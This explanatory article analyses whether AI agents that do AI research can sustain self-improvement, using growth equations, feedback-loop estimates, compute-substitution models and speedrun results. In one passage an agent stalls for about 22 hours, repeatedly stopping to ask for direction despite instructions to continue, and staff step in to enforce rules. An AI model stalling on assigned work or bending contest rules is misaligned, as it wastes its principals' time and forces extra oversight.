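According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), agents that rewrite their own code slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can measure. A team from Cambridge, NVIDIA and Flower Labs has developed a method meant to let agents keep improving past that point.

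### The apple-picking model

Several of these searches produced quick gains and then slowed. On PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving its results after about five hours. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) found that models searching for better training methods often produced meaningful ideas but tended to run out of them early. Cunningham and Shetty of METR explain this pattern with the mathematical model behind METR's comparison of research to picking apples. In that model, agents search faster than people but can find only some of the improvements, while people can in principle find all of them.

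With all possible improvements counted as 1, the share still undiscovered is

remaining = h·exp(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h)·exp(−r_H·x_H)

The symbols mean:

- h is the share of improvements that agents can reach.
- x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents.
- r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find improvements per unit of spending.

The first term covers the improvements that agents can find, which people are also searching for. The second covers the rest, which only people can find. Each exponential gives the share still undiscovered after a given amount of searching. Every further unit of spending reduces that share by the same proportion, because new improvements take longer to find as more are discovered.

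Suppose agents can reach 60 percent of the improvements and search five times as fast as people, so h = 0.6, r_A = 5 and r_H = 1, and suppose nobody has found any improvements yet. The table shows what happens as the budget goes to agents. At each point, it also shows how much a little more spending on agents or people would find, per unit spent.

| Spent on agents | Improvements remaining | Rate if the next money goes to agents | Rate if it goes to people |
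|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 76% | 1.82 | 0.76 |
| 0.20 | 62% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 0.36 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 45% | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Agents are the better buy until spending reaches about 0.36 units. By then they have found five sixths of what they can reach, which is half of all improvements. Everything after that should go to people. Spending on people shrinks both terms of the formula in the same proportion, so agents never become the better buy again. The general formula for the switching point is

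x_A = (1 / r_A) · ln[ h·(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − h)·r_H) ]

With the numbers above, this is ln(6) / 5, or 0.36. It applies only if h·r_A is greater than r_H; otherwise people are the better choice from the start.

### Why a second run adds little

After the first 0.36 units, half of the improvements remain, but only a fifth of those are within the agents' reach. Here is what another 0.36 units would find:

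| Who gets the next 0.36 units | Further improvements found, as a share of the original total |
|---|---|
| The same agents | 8% |
| People | 15% |
| Better agents that search no faster but can reach 80% of improvements | 25% |

A better agent helps most if it can find improvements that the old one couldn't. If it only searched faster, it would find the remaining tenth of the improvements sooner and then stop. Because a more capable agent can find new improvements, the model predicts a burst of progress whenever developers release one. After each burst, progress slows to the pace of human researchers. Economists who study AI research usually assume instead that AI either makes every researcher more productive or replaces researchers altogether, and both assumptions lead to a lasting acceleration.

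The model also explains why an agent's measured ability depends on where it starts. In the example, agents working alone do better than people working alone on any budget up to about 0.9 units. This limit is METR's expenditure horizon. But if both start from where the first agent run ended, people do better on every budget, so the same agent has a horizon of zero. A similar effect may explain the gap between Claude's 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's test and the gains of about 1 percent in METR's speedrun experiment, because contestants had already been working on the speedrun code for almost two years. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in March 2026 could add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to a well-optimised program.

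One weakness is that the model defines an easy improvement as whatever an agent can find, so one can always explain an agent's success by saying the improvement was easy. The model makes a testable prediction only about what happens when people run the same agent again or replace it with a better one. It also assumes that discoveries are independent of one another and that agents don't make people faster.

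### Results since April 2026

Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, ran agents long enough to see whether they would run out of ideas. The agents competed in a version of the NanoGPT speedrun in which contestants may change little except the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's numbers during training. The score is the number of training steps a model needs to reach a set level of performance. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents, running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

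The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they needed new human records to keep improving. In one round, Prime Intellect accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither agent beat the baseline. This fits the prediction that an agent soon exhausts the improvements it can reach. But the model leaves out that people's discoveries can bring further improvements within an agent's reach, so in practice h can rise even if the agent stays the same. Claude's record, for example, used Contra-Muon, a method that another contestant published during the contest and that Claude found only after staff restarted the agent.

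The agents were also not fully autonomous. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to enforce the rules or to stop an agent from concentrating on one method. In the first round, Claude spent about 22 hours idle because it kept stopping to ask for direction, despite instructions to continue.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* later compared 18 models on a similar task without internet access. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record had by then fallen to 2,600. The table shows how much of that gap some of the models closed in their best runs.

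| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

As the model predicts, better agents got further. But Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day, so its gains continued well beyond an initial burst. Small differences in the table mean little, because results varied considerably between runs of the same AI model and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising runs.

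According to Prime Intellect, almost all the models found the same winning ideas, and the stronger ones did better because they ran better experiments. Weaker models abandoned an approach after one bad result or blamed the idea when their own code had crashed. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 even tested pairs of changes that hurt results separately but improved them together. This fits the apple-picking model less well, because an agent's reach depends partly on patience and careful statistics, and some improvements come within reach only in combination.

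Reach also depends on the scaffold. In *TrainExplorer*, the model GLM-5.2 scored 39.0 percent on PostTrainBench, compared with 31.7 percent in an ordinary coding agent. Agents on this benchmark usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then keep adjusting it instead of trying anything else. To avoid this, *TrainExplorer* first has an agent list possible strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers. It then changes one component at a time to show which change helped. It switched strategy 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for the ordinary agent. Like the different starting points in Anthropic's experiment, this switching makes further runs more useful by sending them to different parts of the tree. But because the strategies came from published research, the system was drawing on people's earlier discoveries.

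The AI company Recursive has reported gains on problems that other agents had already worked on extensively. Dozens of people and hundreds of their agents had been improving on Karpathy's autoresearch result in a shared project. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that Recursive's system found a solution that reached the quality of Karpathy's original overnight run about 1.3 times as fast in training as the project's best solution. The system also cut the main NanoGPT speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, or 2.8 percent. Two contributors estimated to METR that a 1 percent improvement takes 16 hours of human work, so this gain equals about 44 hours. If all agents could find the same improvements, a gain as large as the one on Karpathy's result would be surprising after so many earlier runs. Recursive's system runs many lines of research in parallel and combines the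 promising ones, which may have let it find improvements that other agents could not.

### Are the agents' ideas getting deeper?

In April, METR (2026) classified the 77 speedrun records set by March by how original they were. Its one example of a breakthrough was Muon, a new optimizer that developers have since adopted for much larger models. Four records credited an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated all four shallow or moderate, with ideas such as fusing steps of a calculation to save time. But recent human records were similar, so four cases were too few to show that agents had shallower ideas. One of the agents also discovered that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months.

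Later results go beyond such adjustments. One of Recursive's biggest gains came from a richer way for the model to use the text immediately before each word, and its best solutions combined this with changes to the architecture and the optimizer. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. One approach kept only the training examples whose labels best matched the strong model's way of grouping similar examples, and it recovered 75 percent of the gap. Wen and colleagues call this idea alien, though they could still understand it.

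None of these ideas has been as influential as Muon, and Prime Intellect saw no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 later runs. Recursive also notes that its models may have known many published techniques from their training. The evidence is therefore strongest that agents can combine existing ideas in more sophisticated ways. But these experiments did not use the newest models, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the theorems of autumn 2026 suggest that models can contribute deep ideas, at least in mathematics.

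Agents may not need deep ideas to make a large difference. Contestants in the speedrun made training 31 times as fast, and METR attributes a factor of about 21 to shallow and moderate ideas, which would leave a factor of only about 1.5 for deeper ones. But that calculation treats the ideas as separate, and some of the shallow ones depended on deeper ones. In November 2024, for example, a contestant adapted connections between distant layers from a 2015 image-processing design. The change made training only 8 percent faster, but later contestants kept building on it.

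## When does self-improvement speed itself up, and when does it fade?

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun built on one another's ideas, but they also used up the easy ones, so each gain took more work than the last. AI systems that improve AI would face both effects, and every improvement would also let them do more research. An equation from economics shows when this feedback speeds up progress and when progress slows despite it.

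### The growth equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones described technological progress with an equation that researchers now apply to AI:

Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the amount by which it rises per unit of time, L is research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is. The exponents describe two obstacles:

- λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 52 percent, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way.
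- β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts that growth rate by 29 percent unless more researchers join.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have followed this pattern, needing ever more research effort to keep progress steady.

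Now suppose that AI does all the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual assumption, L = C·A, where C is the compute that runs the AI researchers. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

Ȧ = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

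For example, let β be 0.5. After efficiency doubles, ideas are harder to find, and with λ at 0.6 it takes 1.78 times as much labour to keep growth at the same rate. The doubling supplies twice as much labour, so growth speeds up. With λ at 0.4, it takes 2.38 times as much labour, which is more than the doubling supplies, so growth slows. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

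| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | 0.93 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Time for 4 doublings | 1.8 years | 2 years | 2.2 years |
| Time for 10 doublings | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| Time for 20 doublings | 5.6 years | 10 years | 21 years |
| Time for infinitely many | 7.5 years | Never happens | Never happens |

In the first column, infinitely many doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first. Mathematicians call the point where efficiency would become infinite a singularity. Nobody expects efficiency to become infinite, but the equation could describe a long stretch of progress before something stops it. The early rows also show that an acceleration would be hard to recognise. After four doublings, when efficiency has risen sixteenfold, the accelerating case is only about five months ahead of the fading one.

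In this version AI gets cheaper to run but no smarter, so Ord calls it a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on their own intelligence. But the equation also makes the optimistic assumptions that AI can do every part of the research and that extra labour stays useful when compute is fixed.

The letter r means different things in different papers on AI progress. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, while other work uses it for the ratio λ/β. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 in either sense, but the same value of r can imply different rates of acceleration. If Ord's r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, whereas if the ratio is 2, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, each doubling takes 81 percent as long as the last.

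### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers can find out whether λ is greater than β without measuring either of them. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate while research effort also grew, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It follows that

λ / β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

with both growth rates measured in logarithms. This ratio is the return to research, or the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles.

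Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that the ratio is probably above 1. They found that AI software was likely improving faster than the number of human researchers was growing. In their model, AI systems that could fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better systems within months, even on the same computers.

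Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio at about 1, which is exactly on the borderline. They take efficiency to triple every year, and research effort too, since staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. But they also list other estimates of the growth in efficiency. If research effort triples every year, these imply very different returns:

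| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at the scale of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The estimates vary so much partly because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers usually estimate it as the improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain, but companies have published little about that compute since 2024.

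The growth of research effort is also uncertain. If a company's staff doubles every year while efficiency triples, the return is 1.6. But if half of its research budget goes to computing, and computing grows 3.3-fold a year, total effort grows faster and the return falls to 1.2. Eth and Davidson counted only researchers, so their estimate may be too high. Headcounts also include many employees who do no research.

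How quickly progress would speed up depends on the difference between λ and β, so even a precise estimate of their ratio would not be enough to predict it. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the last. With λ at 0.12 and β at 0.1, the ratio is the same, but each doubling takes only 1 percent less time. It is unsurprising, then, that experts "disagree wildly" about this kind of explosion (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*).

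### Several loops at once

Jones's equation needs an extra assumption before it can describe research that people and AI do together. Cunningham and colleagues avoid that assumption by breaking the feedback into links and measuring the strength of each as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. They multiply the elasticities along each loop, then add the results for all the loops. If the total is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

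The basic version of the model has two loops. In one, existing algorithms affect how easy it is to find new ones, with a strength of 1−β. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. Suppose that β is 0.5, that 1 percent more efficiency raises capability by 0.8 percent, and that 1 percent more capability raises research output by 0.5 percent. The combined strength of the loops is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is below 1, so progress slows. If 1 percent more capability raised research output by 0.7 percent instead, the combined strength would be 1.06 and progress would speed up.

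People could still be doing some of the research in either case, so a company might pass the threshold before it had automated everything. It might also automate everything and remain below the threshold, so Good's intelligence explosion might not happen even with full automation, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

The links can also weaken as progress continues. Suppose that training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45 percent, but making it a thousand times cheaper cuts the total by only about 50 percent, because the cost of the other process doesn't change. Some algorithms also have a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. In both cases AI would speed up progress only for a while, much as in the apple-picking model,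 where agents soon find all the improvements within their reach.

Other loops run through the economy. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better again. Combined with the loop through algorithms, these loops could speed up progress even if the algorithm loop were too weak by itself. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower and leave them out of their calculation. These loops are also hard to measure, because AI companies currently fund most of their spending with investors' money, which depends on what investors expect AI to earn.

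### How close is AI to the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation with Epoch's Capabilities Index. Among existing models, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency would do the same. One extra point then takes about 15 percent more efficiency. If the return to research is 1, keeping up the pace after that gain takes 15 percent more research effort. The feedback sustains itself if a model that is one point better adds at least 15 percent to research effort.

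Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller than 15 percent per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, while 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

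Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. The condition also concerns the productivity of research as a whole, and engineers' work is only part of that.

Other reasonable numbers give the opposite result. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and the return to research is 2.1, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent estimated from Anthropic's survey. That 9 percent is also an average over 16 points, and the most recent points may have added more. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four would have added 19 percent, enough to pass even the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably growing, because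 the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The effect of more capable AI on research is the least known link. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it from companies' spending:

research gain per index point = γ × share of research spending that goes on running AI

The number γ measures how much a better AI model is worth in extra copies of the old one. Older data suggest γ is 0.15 to 0.3, so a model one point better would be worth roughly as much as 15 to 30 percent more copies. The formula assumes companies divide their budgets sensibly, so that each input's share of spending reflects how much it contributes.

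At the upper value of γ, a company would need to spend about half of its research budget on running AI to reach the 15 percent threshold, and at the lower value even the whole budget would fall slightly short. No company publishes the share it spends on running AI. OpenAI has reported that the part of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, but without the starting level, the growth figure is little help in estimating how large that part is now. The values of γ come from a 2023 report and combine studies of different tasks, so they may not apply to current agents.

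The paper's two METR authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They write that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is most useful for showing which measurements would change the answer. A better estimate of how much each new model adds to research would help more than a more precise figure for the return to research, which companies could pin down by releasing data they already have.

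### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In Jones's equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. He writes the growth of A as Ȧ = f(A), where f can be any positive function. A small increase dA then takes a time of dA / f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

added up from the starting level to infinity. If f(A) is A^1.1, as in the accelerating example, the total is finite. If it is A·log(A), growth is still faster than any exponential, but the total is infinite and A never gets there. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the number grew, because they learned from each other.

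This might matter little by itself, because few functions lie between exponential growth and growth to infinity. But the equation also assumes that each improvement immediately helps produce the next. In reality, a company has to devise a change, build it into a system and deploy that system before the change can contribute anything. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, there can be only a finite number of cycles before any date. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite, however large the gains become. Infinity is possible only if two conditions hold:

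1. The lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time.
2. The improvements from all the cycles add up to an unlimited amount.

If cycles shorten too slowly, even enormous gains per cycle can't make A infinite in a finite time. Suppose the second cycle takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on. These lengths add up to an infinite time, so A stays finite at every date, even if each cycle multiplies it by 2^A. If the nth cycle instead takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first, the lengths add up to about 100 times the first cycle. A then reaches infinity within that time, even if the nth cycle adds only 1/n to it.

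In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in which AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run on the faster computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes only one year. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into four years.

In the accelerating example with λ at 0.6, efficiency becomes infinite after about 7.5 years. If the cycles instead have a fixed length, with improvements taking effect only once every three months, efficiency has increased about two-million-fold by then. That increase is still so large that ruling out infinite efficiency does little to rule out danger. Ord also points out that AI could make research dangerously fast without this kind of acceleration. If it sped up all research by a constant factor of ten, each year would bring a decade of progress.

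His result implies that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth will lead to a singularity, because strong links may weaken and weak ones may strengthen. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 would be faster than exponential, but it need not lead to a singularity. Similarly, passing the 15 percent threshold would show that progress was speeding up at that moment, but not how long the acceleration would last.

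### What sets the length of a cycle?

AI systems can improve AI in several ways, and some take much longer than others. A scaffold can be changed in seconds. Better pretraining takes months, because a company has to complete a training run before it can use the new model. Ord estimates that a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on chips, would take decades to design.

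The shortest cycles also affect the smallest part of the system. For example, AIDE² improved its own scaffold but not the language models inside it. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly unless something else changes too. His judgement doesn't follow from the mathematics, but it fits how quickly many agents have run out of ideas on fixed problems.

AI could shorten the longer cycles by making training faster, and each faster training run would bring the next model sooner. Ord thinks this would reach a limit, since some minimum time has to pass before an improvement can take effect. If each cycle brings the same percentage gain, he expects progress to go through four phases:

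1. People do the research, and progress is exponential.
2. AI takes over more of the work and cycles get shorter, so progress is faster than exponential.
3. Cycles reach their minimum length, and progress is exponential again but much faster than before.
4. AI approaches some limit on its abilities, and progress levels off.

If a company improved efficiency by 50 percent per cycle and completed two cycles a year, its efficiency would rise 2.25-fold annually. If it shortened the cycle to one month, efficiency would rise about 130-fold a year and keep growing at that rate. How much growth could accelerate before the third phase depends mostly on how far the longest necessary step can shrink. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their cycle times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Those figures would be easier to interpret than most measures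 of intelligence.

### Naam's case for a weak loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, thinks the feedback is much too weak for an explosion and estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, 2026). His chart of the loop's strength uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures, 9 and 15 percent, differ by a factor of less than two. If the return to research is 1, Naam's range would mean that AI had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 index points. That is far below what Anthropic's staff reported but close to the lower end of METR's survey.

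Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, condenses Naam's case into four arguments:

- AI can automate only short pieces of AI research.
- Each increase in capability speeds up research by less than the one before.
- Faster progress takes exponentially more compute and money.
- There is no sign yet that progress is speeding up.

Naam bases the first argument on the short task lengths that OpenAI and Google measured internally, which he compares with those in *AI 2027*, an influential scenario in which AI research soon accelerates dramatically. He calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, the scenario's task lengths are 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. This is good evidence against the scenario's timetable but weaker evidence about how strong the feedback is, because AI that can reliably do only short tasks may still save researchers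 a great deal of time if there are many such tasks.

Arguments about diminishing returns depend heavily on the scale used to measure capability. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a given player. On Epoch's index, each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points, so equal steps take exponentially more compute and returns appear to diminish. Cunningham and colleagues instead use the exponential of the index, on which each doubling multiplies capability about 90-fold, and the same data show steeply increasing returns. Neither scale is obviously the right one.

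This objection doesn't affect Naam's estimate of the loop's strength in the same way. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, changing the scale alters two of the links in opposite directions, so their product stays the same. The estimate depends on how much AI has added to research, the least certain number in the calculation.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. According to Smith, they found that every unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But in Jones's equation, ideas getting harder to find only means that β is above zero, which is also true in the accelerating example. Progress would fade only if the difficulty of finding ideas grew faster than better AI could offset it.

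Naam's fourth argument is now in doubt. Garicano and Imas found that AI progress has accelerated, and Smith quotes a November report in which METR attributes most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. That report relies on unpublished data and Anthropic's own index, so outsiders can't check it fully. Naam allows that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

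The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith also quotes, expects AI to progress in AI research as it did in mathematics, where models went from failing at simple arithmetic to solving famous problems within a few years. He thinks both fields have answers that a computer can check and many easy discoveries for a persistent, well-read system. If he is right, AI's contribution to research would jump instead of rising gradually, and an estimate based on the past two years could soon be out of date. Patel adds that AI already works at about ten times human speed. But faster researchers would not shorten a months-long pretraining run, and they would still need chips for their experiments.

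## How far does a fixed supply of compute limit self-improvement?

Researchers usually have to test an idea for training a better model to find out whether it works, and every test uses chips. If AI systems multiplied the number of researchers while the number of chips stayed the same, many of the new researchers would spend their time waiting for results. This limit applies even if AI can do every part of a researcher's job. The growth equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* leaves out this limit because compute appears there only as the means of running AI researchers.

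### Millions of researchers, too few chips

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many automated AI researchers OpenAI could run. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a person's working day. If each automated researcher generated that many tokens a day, OpenAI could run 20 million of them, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an expert AI researcher would need no more compute than existing models, and that OpenAI would reserve no inference compute for customers.

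These researchers would have very little compute for experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and about half of its compute that year went to research and development. If all of that half were available for experiments, 3,000 human researchers would have about 290 chips each, while 20 million AI researchers would each have one chip for about an hour a day.

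The company could run fewer AI researchers and use their chips for experiments. But it would also need chips for the large training runs that turn successful ideas into a better model, so it would have to divide the same supply among running the researchers, experiments and training.

### How easily can researchers replace compute?

How much the shortage matters depends on whether extra thought can make up for missing experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When σ is close to 0, the two inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is very large, they are almost interchangeable. The standard formula is

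F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research output, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. When σ = 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ · L^(1−γ).

Suppose labour and compute have equal weights, compute stays at its current level, and AI supplies ten times as much labour. If σ is 0.5, output rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.8 times its current level. As labour grows without limit, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1/0.5, or twice its current level. The table shows results for other values, ignoring duplicated effort.

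| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8× | 2.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100-fold | 2.0× | 6.0× | 10× | 30× |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0× | 10× | 32× | 266× |
| Unlimited | 2× | 32× | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Output has a ceiling only if σ is below 1, and that ceiling is (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)) times current output. With ten times as much labour, the results for different values of σ differ by a factor of little more than two, so people who disagree about σ can still agree that the first AI researchers would be useful. With a thousand times as much labour, the difference grows to a factor of more than 100.

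Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when progress would keep speeding up with compute fixed and AI doing all the research. In the terms of the growth equation, where λ accounts for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find, the conditions are:

| Value of σ | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1−γ)·λ > β |
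| Below 1 | β < 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

The earlier accelerating example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, still accelerates if σ is above 1. If σ is 1 and the weights are equal, the left side falls to 0.3 and progress fades, although research output has no ceiling. Progress would accelerate only if compute's weight were below one sixth. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition for σ below 1 implausible, because if it held, human researchers alone could cause an explosion. But progress that eventually fades could still be very fast for a while. At σ = 0.83, research could in principle run at up to 32 times its current rate.

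### Four companies, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute, then

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If the company responds by using ten times as much compute per employee, σ is 1. If it uses only about three times as much, σ is 0.5.

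Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu get a σ of 2.58, which means a tenfold fall in the relative price goes with a 380-fold rise in compute per employee. On this estimate, a fixed supply of compute would not stop an explosion.

The second version differs only in assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, rather than just compute. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. Yet companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. A company that spends a growing share on something as its price rises probably can't do without it, whereas if the price were falling, the company would probably be using it to replace other things. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10.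 A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. One argument for the second version is that accounting for the size of the largest models changed the result, which should not have happened if the first version were correct. But the second version relies more heavily on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments a company has enough compute to run, which is one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure.

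The exact fraction wouldn't matter if it had stayed the same, because a constant factor doesn't affect the estimate of σ. If it changed a lot, the result could be badly wrong. Even the 2024 figure is uncertain. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that training runs for OpenAI's released models took only 9.6 percent of its research and development compute that year. The rest of that compute would then be about nine times as large as training compute, instead of a third as large. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of training.

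The first estimate isn't very stable either. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with another way of calculating compute prices. An estimate of 0.89 implies a ceiling at roughly 300 times current output with equal weights. All these results come from at most 27 yearly observations, and many of the wages are guesses based on sources such as job advertisements.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help determine the weights but probably not σ, because no manager could judge progress precisely enough. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises output by a factor of 1.33 if σ is 0.5, 1.41 if it is 1, and 1.46 if it is 2. Cunningham and colleagues also propose giving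 teams randomly chosen amounts of AI labour and compute. This experiment would be more informative if some teams received a hundred times as much labour as others, because predicted output varies much more with σ at that scale.

### Can research get by with less compute?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the earlier study of a software explosion with Eth, answers the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Estimates of σ from other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which with equal weights would limit AI research to between 2 and 100 times its current speed. Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research, partly because they often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer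 to 1, perhaps because firms find new ways to use whatever they have plenty of. Human organisations may need years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. These are good reasons not to rely on a low estimate, but they aren't evidence that σ is high in AI research.

Davidson also argues that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If training a model of a given quality takes half as much compute, a company can run twice as many experiments at that quality. If AI researchers also need half as much compute to run, both inputs double, and so does research output, whatever the value of σ. The condition for acceleration is then again λ > β, so the compute objection no longer applies.

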